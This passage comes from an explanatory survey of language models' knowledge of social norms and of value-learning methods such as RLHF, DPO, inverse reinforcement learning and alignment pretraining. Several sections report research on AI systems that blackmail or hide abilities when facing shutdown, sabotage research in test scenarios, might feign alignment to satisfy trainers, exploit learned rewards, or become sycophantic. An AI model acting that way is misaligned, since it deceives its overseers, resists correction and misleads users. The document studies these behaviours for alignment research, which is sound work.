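Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues found that the models did better on behaviours that disapproving people would call vulgar, and suggest this is because writers discuss cultural differences over such behaviours more openly. That would seriously limit Riedl and Harrison's assumption that a culture's writing carries its unspoken values, since people write little about how acceptable it is to talk.

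When the researchers didn't name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. Claude's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. Yet the ratings were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so the models seem to default to a somewhat inaccurate picture of Americans.

Changing the wording of the question or the rating scale did not change the main results. Asking in the local language improved accuracy slightly, but no model reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whose people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Three of the models also failed to identify how norms had changed over 20 years. They got the direction of change right for 46 to 52 per cent of scenarios, while guessing that everything had become more acceptable would have been right for 56 per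 cent.

The survey's samples weren't nationally representative, and about 70 per cent of the participants in an average society were students. But students' ratings were almost identical to everyone else's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its answers. The four models in the study date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Models can also wrongly predict how observers react when someone breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models' predictions with people's answers about how observers would feel and respond. The models predicted more punishment and intervention than people did. The open-source models overestimated observers' anger by up to 27 per cent, while the closed models predicted too much contempt from strangers and distant acquaintances. A machine that uses a language model to decide how to respond to a breach could therefore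 overreact even if the model identified the norm correctly.

### Norms that depend on a physical setting

A survey question names the behaviour, but a robot often has to work out which norm is relevant. Scheutz and others at Tufts studied this in *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026). In one example, someone in a shared kitchen asks for a mug when one is clean and two have leftover coffee in them. The person probably wants the clean one if they are about to serve drinks, but a dirty one if they are washing up.

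The researchers wrote 120 scenes of this kind and showed them to human participants. They kept the 51 in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most, and used templates to turn these into 9,000 variations. They then asked 12 models, most of them small, which object the speaker meant. GPT-4.1 did best, with 57 per cent correct from an ordinary description and 60 per cent when the researchers added a version in formal logic. The smaller models' scores depended heavily on how the scene was presented. Adding the formal version, which described the same scene, raised one model's score from 28 to 47 per cent and lowered another's from 34 to 12.

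When the researchers also listed the norms, GPT-4.1's score rose to 99.6 per cent. Abrams and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lack strong knowledge of the norms, but GPT-4.1 very likely knows that people prefer clean mugs. The list may have helped mainly by specifying which of several reasonable considerations the researchers had in mind. People found the scenes ambiguous too. Depending on the norm, they chose only the expected object 31 to 65 per cent of the time, and often selected others as well. Still, a short list of rules made a capable model far more reliable, which supports Scheutz's earlier case for giving machines explicit principles.

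*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested whether models can recognise norms in pictures. Its questions were about 30 short stories and 30 matching four-panel comic strips on littering, queueing, punctuality, knocking on doors and giving up a seat. In some stories the characters followed the norm, and in others they broke it and someone corrected them. In the most complicated version, a character punished bystanders for failing to punish the offender.

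GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL answered more than 96 per cent of the questions about the text correctly, though the text may have been unusually easy for GPT-4o, which had generated both the stories and the comic strips. All five models had trouble with the more complex norms, and all did worse with pictures, although the pictures were clear enough for people. Two outside evaluators, who each looked at one set, agreed with the researchers on about 96 per cent of the answers.

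### Whether the knowledge answers older fears

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4's grasp of right and wrong should make some longstanding pessimists more hopeful. Barnett was addressing Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Barnett's argument depends on the difference between understanding values and specifying them. A machine could understand human values perfectly and be of no help, because it might lie about them or say nothing. To specify values, programmers need something they can consult that judges descriptions of outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to this, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and read the answer. Barnett accepted that making a machine care about the answer was a separate problem,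 but held that MIRI had once considered both problems hard and that specifying values now looked much easier.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting human values into a machine's preferences. On this view, the complexity of those values matters because it makes this step harder. A crude training method might instill simple values correctly, but with complicated ones it is likely to produce a machine that wants something slightly different.

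One commenter suggested that GPT-4 makes the target simple again, because a programmer can now ask the model what is good with a single instruction. Barnett agreed that this was roughly the point. A critic objected that "phone a random person and ask" is just as short an instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others answered that a person on the phone would be too slow and lack the context, whereas the machine could consult a built-in language model at every step. This seems right, but it explains only how the machine would get the advice, not why it would follow it.

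Bensinger expected this to be harder than acquiring knowledge because reality "bites back" against false beliefs, but not in the same way against bad goals. A machine with a poor understanding of chemistry will make bad predictions, whereas a cruel chemist can predict reactions as well as a kind one. A commenter pointed out that training can penalise bad behaviour as consistently as bad predictions. Bensinger answered that a machine might really want to calculate digits of pi, but realise that the best way to achieve this was, for now, to give its trainers what they wanted. Training would then reward it exactly as much as a machine that shared its trainers' goals.

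Much of the argument was about what MIRI had said in the past, and the older texts partly support each side. In a 2017 talk, Soares described Mickey Mouse enchanting a broom to fill a cauldron and ending up with a flooded room. He called the story a "pretty realistic" portrayal of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's goal left out other things he cared about. He then said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and connecting the machine's behaviour to the result. Yudkowsky likewise wrote in his article on updated deference that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for identifying human values had immediately failed. Barnett is therefore right that MIRI treated specification as a serious unsolved problem.

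MIRI was already distinguishing between knowing and caring before GPT-4. Soares's 2015 report on value learning illustrates the distinction with the example of contraceptives. It also warns that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", so it contains both of the problems that Barnett describes. Bensinger's older essay on a genie that "knows but doesn't care" combines these problems differently. The programmers have to write the machine's goal before it is clever enough to understand what they mean, and by the time it does, it already has the wrong goal.

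Language models have mainly changed the order of events described in that essay. In an old exchange cited in the discussion, someone wrote that controlling the planet's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." GPT-4 understood English but could not control much. Barnett quotes the MIRI side acknowledging that it had not expected such good language skills so early. Programmers therefore have a usable, if imperfect, description of human values while they can still decide what to do with it, which is a better position than the one Bensinger described.

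How much better depends on the standard the description has to meet. Soares argued in the discussion that matching human answers to moral questions isn't enough, because a powerful optimiser would search for outcomes far from anything people normally judge. Eriksson and colleagues' results are a modest example of this problem. A machine that relied on those models would be fairly accurate about what most people accept, but would miss more than half of the variation between societies.

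Barnett returned to the argument a year later and put more weight on how models behave. He wrote that people at LessWrong around 2015 had commonly imagined a machine that would follow a flawed goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. This is stronger evidence than any score on a test of moral knowledge, because it concerns what the models do. But it comes mainly from ordinary requests, where doing what the user meant nearly always earns the trainers' approval too.

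### Knowing a norm and following it

Even good experiments on what models know can be misread as evidence of how they behave. Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, praised the study by Strimling and colleagues but criticised a blog post about it for treating knowledge of social norms as if it were a tendency to follow them. People break norms they know. Häggström cited experiments in which some models threatened with modification or shutdown hid their abilities or blackmailed a user. He wrote that there is little doubt that those models had the information that such behaviour was wrong.

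Häggström also quoted a comparison Yudkowsky had made in an interview with imperial China, which chose its officials partly by asking them to write essays on Confucian ethics. The examination was good at finding people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, but it couldn't establish that they would govern ethically. Likewise, a language model's high score on an ethics test rules out ignorance as the explanation for later bad behaviour, at least in the kinds of situation the test covers, and means that engineers may not need to collect the same knowledge again. But it doesn't measure how much weight the model will give that knowledge when it has something to gain by ignoring it.

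To find out whether an agent will act on information about human values, a test has to make good behaviour reduce the agent's reward. Al Nahian and colleagues' Clerk World did this on a small scale. Agents in all three of its designs had access to a classifier that judged whether actions were acceptable, but in two of the designs they almost never gave up reward to help a customer.

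## Experiments that train language models on human choices and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people's judgements the main source of reward, which avoids the conflict that the agents in Clerk World faced. Christiano and colleagues made the approach practical for modern neural networks in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. Researchers at OpenAI then adapted it to language models.

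### Learning a reward from short clips

Christiano and colleagues began with an untrained agent and an untrained reward model. Three processes then ran side by side:

1. The agent acts in its simulated world, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The program selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls the two equally good, or says that they can't compare them.
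3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

The reward model gives each clip a total reward, r. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the noisily rational formula for two options, written in terms of the difference between their rewards. If the clips have equal rewards, the probability is 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win.

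The program fits the reward model using a penalty equal to −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the model scores clip A one point above clip B. If the person chooses A, the penalty is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chooses B, the penalty is −log 0.27 = 1.31, and the program adjusts the rewards to narrow the gap. Over hundreds of choices, clips that people like end up with higher rewards.

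On a set of simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some Atari games, but they never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The more important test was a task with no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons that the researchers made in less than an hour. They didn't have to demonstrate a backflip with the robot's body or write a formula for one. The method was also cheap, as Christiano and colleagues put the cost for an Atari game at about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of human labour at the US minimum wage.

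### From backflips to instructions

The first experiments with language models used GPT-2. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Raters chose the best of four continuations. After 5,000 of these choices, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. For the cheerful style, they preferred it 77 per cent of the time to text from a model trained with rewards from an automatic classifier of positive and negative reviews.

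A language model that only maximises a learned reward can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

total reward = r(y) − λ × log(P_new(y) / P_old(y))

Here y is the model's answer, P_new is the probability the model now gives it, P_old is the probability the original model gave it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points. The penalty keeps the text coherent and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was fitted.

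In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and others at OpenAI used comparisons between pairs of summaries to train models to summarise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to almost any task a customer might request. The researchers started with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this made the comparisons much quicker to collect. The researchers fitted a reward model to them and then used it for reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to produce InstructGPT.

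The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning alone about 73 per cent of the time. This last comparison best isolates the effect of the reward model, and it shows that people's choices added a good deal to what their demonstrations had taught.

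InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent against 41) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in any broader sense. The contractors often had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer had wanted, and they agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72 per cent of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had been trained on, and 70 per cent of those made by other contractors. The learned reward therefore carried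 over to new raters, but all the raters came from the same few suppliers.

### What RLHF keeps from inverse reinforcement learning

RLHF treats human choices as evidence of a hidden reward function, estimates that function, and trains an agent to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) follows the same steps. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes learning from preferences as having the same goal as IRL but using different evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) makes the link more systematically. It classifies both as methods that must learn the reward and can try out new behaviour while learning, with IRL using data on behaviour and RLHF using preferences.

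An agent can also learn from both kinds of data. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a person first demonstrates a game and then compares clips of the agent playing it. The agent infers one reward function from the demonstrations and comparisons.

These experiments also kept the exponential choice formula, and with it some of the ambiguity of IRL. For example, adding 10 points to every answer's reward doesn't change the predicted choices. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' own answers had an average reward of 0.

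Reward learning is easier for language than for the physical world in one respect, because the effect of each action is known. As Sun and van der Schaar note, when a language model adds a token (a word or piece of a word), the new text is always the old text plus that token. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that IRL can go badly wrong when its assumptions about how the world responds to actions are slightly off, but this problem doesn't arise when a model writes a single answer. The advantage disappears when the model has to act on a website or talk with a person, because the response is no longer certain.

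### What RLHF leaves out

In the assistance game, the machine is unsure of the goal, which gives it a reason to ask questions and accept correction. The 2017 version of RLHF made limited use of this kind of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the data, averaged their predictions, and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, however, the agents learned better from pairs chosen at random.

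InstructGPT was trained with a single reward model that gave each answer one number. A reliable score and a very uncertain one could be the same number, so the scores gave training no way to distinguish between them. A penalty for moving away from the original model made training somewhat more cautious, but it depended only on how much an answer's probability had changed, and was no larger for answers the reward model was likely to misjudge.

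RLHF also gives the person no way to act on the task alongside the model. InstructGPT contractors ranked finished answers to requests that other people had usually written. In the assistance game, by contrast, a person can make one paperclip and one staple to show a robot that both are worth having.

These methods still account for human error, but only in a very simple way. The choice formula allows for mistakes but assumes that they become extremely rare when one option is much better. If one option scores 5 points higher than the other, the formula predicts that people will choose it 99.3 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, so they added a 10 per cent chance of a random answer, which lowers the figure to 94.4 per cent. The formula that Ouyang and colleagues give for fitting InstructGPT's reward model has no such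 term.

Neither version can represent people who share a bias or who want different things. Suppose 73 per cent of raters choose answer A over answer B, so the formula scores A 1 point above B. That result could come from a group in which everyone mildly prefers A and sometimes chooses B by accident, or from one in which about three-quarters strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. Earlier researchers had tried to model temptation and false beliefs in detail, whereas RLHF treats every choice that departs from the common reward as noise.

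### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the same choice formula without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from a mathematical fact about the penalised reward. For any reward r, the model that earns the highest total reward on average satisfies

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(r(y) / λ)

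In other words, the best policy keeps the original model's probabilities but multiplies them by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ × log(P_new(y) / P_old(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of one answer from that of another. The choice formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(λ × log(P_new(A) / P_old(A)) − λ × log(P_new(B) / P_old(B)))

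The language model can supply every probability in this formula, so DPO adjusts the model directly until its probabilities predict people's choices. For example, if λ is 0.5 and training has multiplied the ratio of A's probability to B's by 7.4, the implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log 7.4 = 1, and the predicted probability of choosing A is again 0.73. DPO therefore drops the separate network but keeps the assumption that people are noisily rational.

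How well DPO works depends on the model it starts from. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, treated GPT-5.1's answers as preferred and a small model's own answers as rejected. When they applied DPO directly to the small model, another language model acting as judge preferred the result to the original only 47 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When they first trained the small model to imitate GPT-5.1's answers, the judge preferred it to the original 79 per cent of the time after imitation alone and 82 per cent after DPO was added.

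### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy demonstrations one token at a time. If the model makes an early mistake, it can end up continuing a text unlike any of the demonstrations and make more mistakes. Because IRL is designed to explain whole sequences of actions, several groups have tested whether models can use it to learn more from the same demonstrations.

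Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that one form of IRL amounts to ordinary fine-tuning with an extra term. For each token a in a demonstration, the training process minimises

−log P(a) + c × (v(s) + log P(a) − γv(s′))²

The first term is ordinary imitation. In the second term, v(s) is the estimated value of the text before the token, v(s′) is the estimated value once the token is added, and γ is the discount. The expression in brackets is the reward implied by choosing that token, apart from scale. The second term links each choice to what comes later and discourages extreme rewards. If c is 0, the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning.

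Wulfmeier and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on summarising, translation and school mathematics. They found small improvements in task performance and a clearer increase in the variety of the models' answers. On their largest T5 model, with about 3 billion parameters, each training step took only about 31 per cent longer than ordinary fine-tuning. An older adversarial form of IRL, which trains a second network to distinguish the model's text from the demonstrations, was much harder to keep stable.

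The inferred rewards contained some information about quality. For summaries, they had a correlation of 0.64 with a standard score based on word overlap with a reference summary. The correlation was 0.43 for translation quality and only 0.17 for correct answers in mathematics, which is too weak to make the rewards a good guide for training a model in mathematics. Rewards derived from ordinary fine-tuning had correlations close to zero.

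#### The problem of recognising the author

A reward model trained to distinguish expert demonstrations from a language model's own answers may learn to recognise who wrote an answer. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, point out that an expert's favourite verbs or formatting can be easier to detect than the expert's good judgement. The language model could then earn reward by copying the formatting.

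Their solution was to fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and compare its answers with those it had given before fine-tuning. Both sets come from versions of the same model, so fewer of the differences between them reflect who wrote them. They used demonstrations by GPT-4 and tested the resulting reward model by having it choose the best of several answers. GPT-4, which also served as the judge, rated the chosen answers better than ordinary answers from the fine-tuned model 68 per cent of the time on a test of harmlessness and 93 per cent on a test of helpfulness.

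Those numbers overstate the contribution of IRL, because any decent way of choosing among several answers should beat taking a single one. A more useful comparison is with a reward model fitted to human preferences, which chose among answers in the same way. Against it, the inferred reward won 42 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 23 per cent, with the rest tied. On helpfulness it won 32 per cent and lost 38 per cent. Demonstrations produced a reward about as good as one from preferences, at least for models of this size.

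#### How much of the gain comes from the reward

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025), Cheng, Ma and colleagues used IRL to train language models to refuse harmful requests. They had a language model write refusals to 7,000 requests in seven categories, such as insults and invasions of privacy, and used these refusals as demonstrations to infer a separate reward model for each category. The method gives a higher reward to a demonstration than to the model's current answer to the same request, so it is close to RLHF in which the demonstration is always the preferred answer.

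Cheng and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it withstood two kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.81 after reinforcement learning with a conventional reward and 0.89 with inferred rewards. The same change raised Qwen-2-7B's score from 0.52 to 0.60. They then weighted the training examples according to how far the model's answers were from the demonstrations and how clearly the reward model separated the two. This raised the scores to 0.94 for Llama and 0.88 for Qwen.

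On Qwen, most of the improvement came from the weighting, which is not specific to IRL and also improved DPO and other standard methods. Without the weighting, Qwen trained with the inferred rewards scored far below the strongest competing method, which scored 0.85. The gain of 0.08 from the inferred rewards is also hard to interpret, because Cheng and colleagues changed the training data too. The conventional version learned from a general collection of preferences, while the IRL version learned from a balanced set of refusals.

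Wiliński and colleagues included a better control. Their reward could depend on only eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. They used IRL to combine these features into a reward that distinguished GPT-5.1's answers from the small model's. The control used reinforcement learning to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without inferring a reward. The table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which a judge preferred the trained model to the original.

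| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Imitation, then the average of the two scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Imitation, then the inferred reward | 85.8% | 61.8% |

Inferring a reward from demonstrations worked better than imitation alone on both models, so demonstrations contain information that imitation misses. The inferred reward clearly outperformed a simple hand-written reward on Qwen but did clearly worse than it on Gemma.

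Language models wrote all the demonstrations in these three experiments, which limits what the results can show about human values. A reward inferred from GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 demonstrations describes how an already trained assistant behaves. Earlier human feedback had shaped that behaviour, so IRL was partly recovering the results of RLHF.

#### A test with a known answer

Researchers can check an inferred reward more strictly on tasks where they know the correct reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes training a model to reason against a critic that learns to distinguish the model's answers from an expert's. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses similar adversarial training to learn a reward for reasoning steps, which can also help locate errors.

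*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest result so far. They trained one language model to solve problems and another, the judge, to estimate whether an answer came from a set of correct examples. The judge saw only final answers, and its estimate was the solver's only reward. At first, the judge can rely on superficial differences, such as length. Once the solver's answers match the examples in those ways, the judge has to use deeper differences, such as whether the sum is right.

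The solver eventually did as well as one rewarded by an answer-checking program at multiplying four-digit numbers, working out chemical formulas, and writing arithmetic expressions that reach a target. Larger judges helped. On the arithmetic expressions, a judge with 32 billion parameters led to better results than the checking program after 4,000 training steps, while imitation alone reached about 45 per cent. Bou and colleagues' method recovered the goal from examples alone, but it was less efficient because they trained it for longer than the versions that used the checker.

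Here the gain does come from inferring a reward, since imitating the same examples worked much worse. But the tasks are unusually favourable, because every reference answer is correct and there is little room for style. Another test used grant proposals, where a judge that has learned to recognise real ones will reward a convincing imitation even if the research it describes is not worth doing.

### When the learned reward is wrong

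Soares warned that a powerful optimiser would push anything missing from its goal to an extreme. Learned rewards also leave things out, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit these gaps. The model's score then keeps rising while its behaviour gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their human comparisons of agents' behaviour at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score any, so they kept the ball going back and forth in the same pattern forever. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and it had no comparisons of this new behaviour to learn the rest from. Ziegler and colleagues found something similar with summaries of online posts. In 71 per cent of cases, people preferred the model that had kept receiving new comparisons during training to the one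 that hadn't. For the simpler task of writing in a cheerful style, new comparisons made no difference.

The 2026 experiment by Wiliński and colleagues shows the process in more detail, because the researchers could read the weights in their reward. GPT-5.1's answers were often longer than the small model's, so the reward favoured length. When the researchers kept this reward fixed, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. By the end, the reward scored a randomly chosen demonstration above a randomly chosen model answer less than 8 per cent of the time, even though the model had become much worse at what the reward was meant to measure.

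Updating the reward during training kept the average length near 648 tokens. A judge then preferred the trained model to the original 86 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent under the fixed reward. Removing length from the list of features worked almost as well, whether the reward was fixed or updated. This supports using rewards that people can read, which Kasenberg and Scheutz had wanted from norm inference, though it helps only if someone recognises the faulty feature.

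For some tasks, developers can replace the learned reward with a program that checks the answer. Bou and colleagues give over-optimisation as a reason why recent methods for teaching models to reason do this. A program can check a sum or run code, but no program can check whether advice to a grieving person was kind.

#### Raters who take shortcuts

New comparisons don't help if the people making them are mistaken. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons to train models to summarise news articles and online posts. The models copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant introductions, so the researchers called them "smart copiers". Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article.

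Raters were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, which partly explains the copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some raters checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. If so, a model could earn a high reward by making its summary's accuracy easy to check, even if the summary wasn't good. The raters and researchers also often disagreed about quality. When choosing the best of four summaries, raters agreed with researchers 46 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent among the researchers themselves and 25 per cent by chance.

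Asking the same raters to evaluate the finished model can't reveal such a problem, because a shortcut that influenced their choices during training will probably influence their evaluation too. This is a practical version of the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann described, which is that choices alone don't show which of them are mistakes.

Flattery can enter in the same way. Suppose that raters, shown two equally accurate answers, choose the more flattering one 60 per cent of the time. The choice formula then scores the flattering answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. If λ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model would give the flattering one about 98 per cent of the time, compared with the raters' 60 per cent.

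This calculation assumes that training finds exactly the best policy, which it rarely does, and that the answers don't differ in any other way. But it explains how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model, as may have happened with the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. A larger λ would weaken this tendency, along with everything else the model had learned from the raters.

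## Experiments that train language models on stories and written principles

Riedl and Harrison hypothesized in 2016 that a machine able to read stories could learn the unspoken values of the culture that produced them. Riedl said in Popular Science's *How Can We Teach Morals To Robots?* that AI "has to be enculturated to adopt the values of a particular society". Their system, Quixote, was not an adequate test of this hypothesis because it processed only a few dozen simple stories about a single situation. Pretraining a language model is the closest thing to a full-scale test, since it uses a vast number of novels, film plots, news reports and arguments about them.

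### Heroes and villains

The trial supports the part of the hypothesis about knowledge. Language models can estimate what Americans consider appropriate better than most Americans can, although they are much worse at judging how this differs between societies. But pretraining uses stories differently from Quixote, which, according to Georgia Tech, was rewarded for acting like a story's protagonist instead of randomly or like the antagonist. Given a detective story, a language model is trained to predict the poisoner's next line as accurately as the detective's, so it learns to continue both.

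*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the values, traits and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. A model can predict text more easily if it can infer who is speaking. On this view, a pretrained model can produce many personas, and later training assembles the assistant from them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a practical reason to take this view seriously. In 2025 its researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail people in fictional scenarios. In one, an AI reads its company's emails and learns that the employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude had treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI tend to go. In a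 related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have become partly attached to a character named Claude.

### Changing the text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether the characters in the training text matter. They trained four language models that differed mainly in what their text said about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added documents written by language models, which made up about 1 per cent of the training tokens. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one set the AI behaved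 well, and in the other it did things like deceive people or seek power.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and a choice between a good and a bad action. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly serve the AI's own goals. The added documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before and after they were trained as assistants.

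| Text about AI | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios | Scenarios like those in the documents, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Guessing would produce the bad action half the time, so the first and third models may have had little tendency either way before assistant training. The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even in scenarios that no document covered. The documents about badly behaved AI also had a clear effect when Tice and colleagues added them late. The rate of bad choices rose to 67 per cent when these documents appeared only in midtraining, a stage of higher-quality text after the main pretraining, and to 74 per cent when they appeared after midtraining.

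The 21 per cent in the table is the most surprising result, because a model trained on billions of tokens about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the ordinary model after both had trained as assistants. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

They also tried fiction, which is closer to what Riedl and Harrison had in mind. One collection, of about 880 million tokens, inserted a cheerful, steadfast AI companion into old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. Another had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character who was given an invented label instead of the name "AI". Both worked far less well than the documents. The second collection seemed to help when the prompt told the model that it was the virtuous character, but the comparison was with the ordinary model, and the story-trained models' text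 also had most other discussion of AI removed, which improves the score by itself.

Tice and colleagues point out that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, and that the good character was often not the main one. The documents also resembled the test much more closely than the stories did. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the work, *Alignment Pretraining*, guessed that this resemblance explained a lot of the effect.

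OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 replication that supports the commenter. The experiment used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

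On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but closer together. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents usually scored about the same. Documents about well-behaved AI led to less blackmail, while documents about badly behaved AI led to better answers on a test of concern for human well-being. Both copies did at least as well as the third. Average scores did not differ significantly in tests where the model could act, including programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may help by making the possibility of misconduct more prominent. If so, the subject of the documents would matter more than how the AI in them behaves.

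### Putting the assistant into the pretraining text

Minder and colleagues tried to give the model the right character from the start. They used another language model to write short comments on about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each comment is in the first person and judges the passage before it by a written list of principles. The same marker introduces these comments and, later, the assistant's answers. The model therefore learns to predict both a villain's speech and the assistant's opinion of it, as two different voices. The comments averaged 53 tokens each and came to 2.7 billion tokens, about half a per cent of the total.

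Minder and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model on moral dilemmas that its training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The model favoured the riskier option 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without comments, and 19 points less often than one trained on the same comments only at the end of pretraining. With a smaller model and a fifth of the text, the differences were only about 2 and 4 points.

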